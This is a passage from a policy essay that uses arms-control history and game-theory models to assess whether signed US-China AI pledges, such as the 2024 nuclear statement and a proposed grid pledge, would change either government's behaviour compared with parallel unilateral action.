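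Many arms agreements were shallow. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues doubt that even the Montreal Protocol was deep, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it. Barrett wrote in 1994 that the protocol might have achieved little more than countries would have separately. Those judgements came too early to cover the later phase-out in developing countries.

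Enforcement became stronger where cooperation deepened. Under the old trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. When governments agreed to reduce trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Three treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made deep cuts in weapons without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties.

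#### Does signing change anything?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a good test. Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other routine dealings with foreigners. The IMF neither rewards them for signing nor punishes them for refusing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005), which studied up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, found that most of the change in countries' policies came before they signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. The study concluded that signing itself had little effect.

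Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and also make them comply more. They matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a plausible range of 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins added that governments may lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for that change too.

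Matching can't rule out that signatories were more determined in ways nobody measured. But even the smallest estimate Simmons and Hopkins consider is substantial. A year after last restricting payments, a country had an 11% chance of doing so again if it had signed and a 24% chance if it had not. A promise about payments probably has more force than one about secret military software, because investors can see a breach and take their money elsewhere.

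### The nuclear statement

By this standard, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has almost no depth. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that neither government's restraint depended on the other's, both would have left the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans even without the statement. Their compliance is therefore no evidence that it works.

MacCarthy and Schonander nonetheless suggest the statement as a possible model for future understandings. Talks on that model could produce pledges that both countries keep but that change little of what they do. Such a pledge may still constrain them later, for example if leaders come to fear a first strike and want automatic retaliation.

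### Four reasons to sign anyway

| What signing might add | Harmony | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the other side | Not needed | Useful if cheats are less likely to sign | Makes cheating more tempting in a single round |
| A shared definition of a breach | Mainly prevents false accusations | Useful | Necessary but not enough |
| A rule for agencies to cite | Useful if an agency gains from a breach | Useful | Only if leaders want to comply |
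| A cost to reputation | Only if the payoffs change | Lowers the threshold a little | Only if the expected loss exceeds the gain |

#### Confidence

A signature is evidence of good faith only if a government that planned to cheat would be less likely to sign than an honest one. In the stag hunt version of the grid pledge, with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2, setting S to −1 puts the assurance threshold at 75%. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is 60% likely to comply. If a cheat would sign as readily as an honest government, Beijing's signature leaves that figure at 60%. If an honest government would always sign but only one cheat in four would, the figure rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, and Washington complies.

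A government that plans to cheat gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a line in a fact sheet. Signing is more convincing if a government first has to win over its legislature, which Simmons and Hopkins consider part of a treaty's value, or admit foreign inspectors. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without any formal AI agreement.

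Non-binding promises can still help if both governments want to comply and each is unsure only whether the other expects it to. A joint announcement could remove that doubt. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment nearly always kept their non-binding pledges when they knew exactly where the danger began.

#### A definition of a breach

In a stag hunt, an honest disagreement about the rules can do as much damage as cheating. Suppose both governments intend to keep the grid pledge, but its wording is so loose that each sees a 30% chance of the other doing something it considers a breach. Each is then only 70% confident in the other, just below the threshold, so the pledge fails. A list of forbidden acts that reduced the chance of a perceived breach to 10% would save the pledge, even if neither government became more honest.

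The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. According to Downs and colleagues, this made it harder to tell whether Japan was breaking its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. But precise terms did not ensure compliance either. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, despite the treaty regime's exact limits on tonnage.

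An agreement works better if it defines a breach as something outsiders can see. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

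The new AI channel is for "serious incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com, and each government can interpret "serious" as it likes. A rule requiring a message whenever an AI agent breaks into a network in the other country would be easier to check, because the victim would sometimes discover the break-in and know whether a message had arrived.

#### A rule for agencies

If an intelligence agency wants to search a foreign power grid for the sake of its own budget, a signed rule gives its lawyers a reason to refuse. The rule won't help if the president or the Communist Party leadership wants the search.

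Governments can also write such rules for themselves, as the Biden administration did for nuclear launches a month before the Lima statement.

Letting courts enforce the pledge might do harm. Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, drawing on studies of private contracts, that outside coercion can crowd out the cooperation that self-interest would have produced. They think domestic courts are generally right to stay out unless the governments clearly wanted them involved.

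#### Reputation

Reputation can keep a government to a harmony pledge after the payoffs change. Suppose the grid pledge starts with R = 4 and T = 2, and better agents later raise T to 4.5. A government that would lose 1 in reputation by breaking its word would still comply, because cheating would net it only 3.5, less than R.

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 3, a government gains 2 by breaking its pledge, so the loss of reputation would have to exceed 2 to deter a breach that was certain to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, the loss would have to exceed 20. Reputation therefore protects a promise not to publish a model's weights much better than a promise about hidden launch software. It also protects clear promises better than vague ones, which a government can deny having broken.

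### The costs of a signature

A signature can mislead the side that relies on it. In the stag hunt above, suppose Washington treats Beijing's signature as strong evidence that Beijing will comply, when a cheat would have signed just as readily. Beijing is still only 60% likely to comply, so Washington would average 2.0 from complying, compared with 2.6 from searching.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns against a similar mistake, pointing out that commentators often treat negotiations as evidence of cooperation, although governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. A government that has signed may also be reluctant to confront a cheat. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

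Talks can also substitute for stronger action. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observes that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. A president who opposed regulation could point to the talks as proof that he was dealing with the danger.

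So far, the talks do not seem to have softened American controls on chips. Washington kept the controls off the agenda in September, according to Stanciuc, and tightened them in November. The talks may also be useful even if they restrain nobody. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something about the United States too.

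#### Would only one side keep its word?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the rule of law would make Americans obey an AI agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its members did not. They compare the cheating they expect from China to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

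Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument. They call international AI governance "a diversion at best" and want the United States to go as fast as possible while denying China chips, software and expertise.

The objection is strong against an unverified pledge in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country that cheats gains at the honest side's expense. It is much weaker against a harmony pledge. For example, if the United States keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches, Americans are safer even if China secretly does not. In a stag hunt, racing regardless would leave both countries in the equilibrium they like less. The Treaty of Versailles is also a poor comparison, because the victors forced it on Germany, which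 had strong reasons to break it.

Dodge and Hochberg may also overstate how tightly the United States binds itself. Downs and colleagues note that the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, although the naval treaty limited such ships to 33,000. The United States justified the difference with a clause on extra protection against attack. The AI pledges are not even treaties, so a president who caught China cheating could abandon them the same day.

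### Acting in parallel

The parallel action that Sheehan proposes needs no signature, because each country acts for its own security and only tells the other what it is doing. He expects the most important decisions to come from within each country rather than from talks between them. But he still wants talks, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it is taking none.

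In harmony, where both countries would comply anyway, setting rules separately works about as well as signing a pledge. The countries avoid a long argument over wording, and each can change its rules as quickly as the technology changes. They lose only the protection that a public promise might give if the payoffs shifted.

Parallel action may also be enough in a stag hunt with a low assurance threshold. In the earlier example, a government needed to be only 20% confident that the other side would cooperate before it would keep dangerous models from terrorists, and a few good briefings could provide that confidence. In Papenhausen's model, with a 12% risk of catastrophe, a pledge not to build superintelligence required 81% confidence, which briefings are unlikely to create.

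In strictly parallel action, neither side's restraint depends on the other's. Schelling's reciprocal approach lets each side make its restraint conditional on the other's without a treaty. *Arms Races and Cooperation* treats this tacit bargaining as a strategy distinct from both unilateral action and negotiation. It considers problems that rivals face, including deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and weak control over their own side. A signed text can reduce misinterpretation and help a government control its agencies, but it does little about deception or poor intelligence.

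Two governments can do without a written agreement when each can easily see and recognise the other's restraint, as with a halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They are more likely to need one to limit "major" military actions, because each could sincerely believe it was complying while the other saw a breach.

Sheehan's warning against trading safety measures for chips will be hard to follow while the dialogue is held within trade consultations. The first session took place there, and China's Commerce Ministry said it would continue to use the consultations for follow-up work, according to Global Times. Officials who are already negotiating over tariffs may find it natural to trade safety measures for concessions too.

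Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that parallel action might not be enough. Parallel action could still prepare the way for a signed pledge. After a year of comparing tests and accident reports, American and Chinese specialists would know much better which breaches each side could detect and which words the two governments understood differently.
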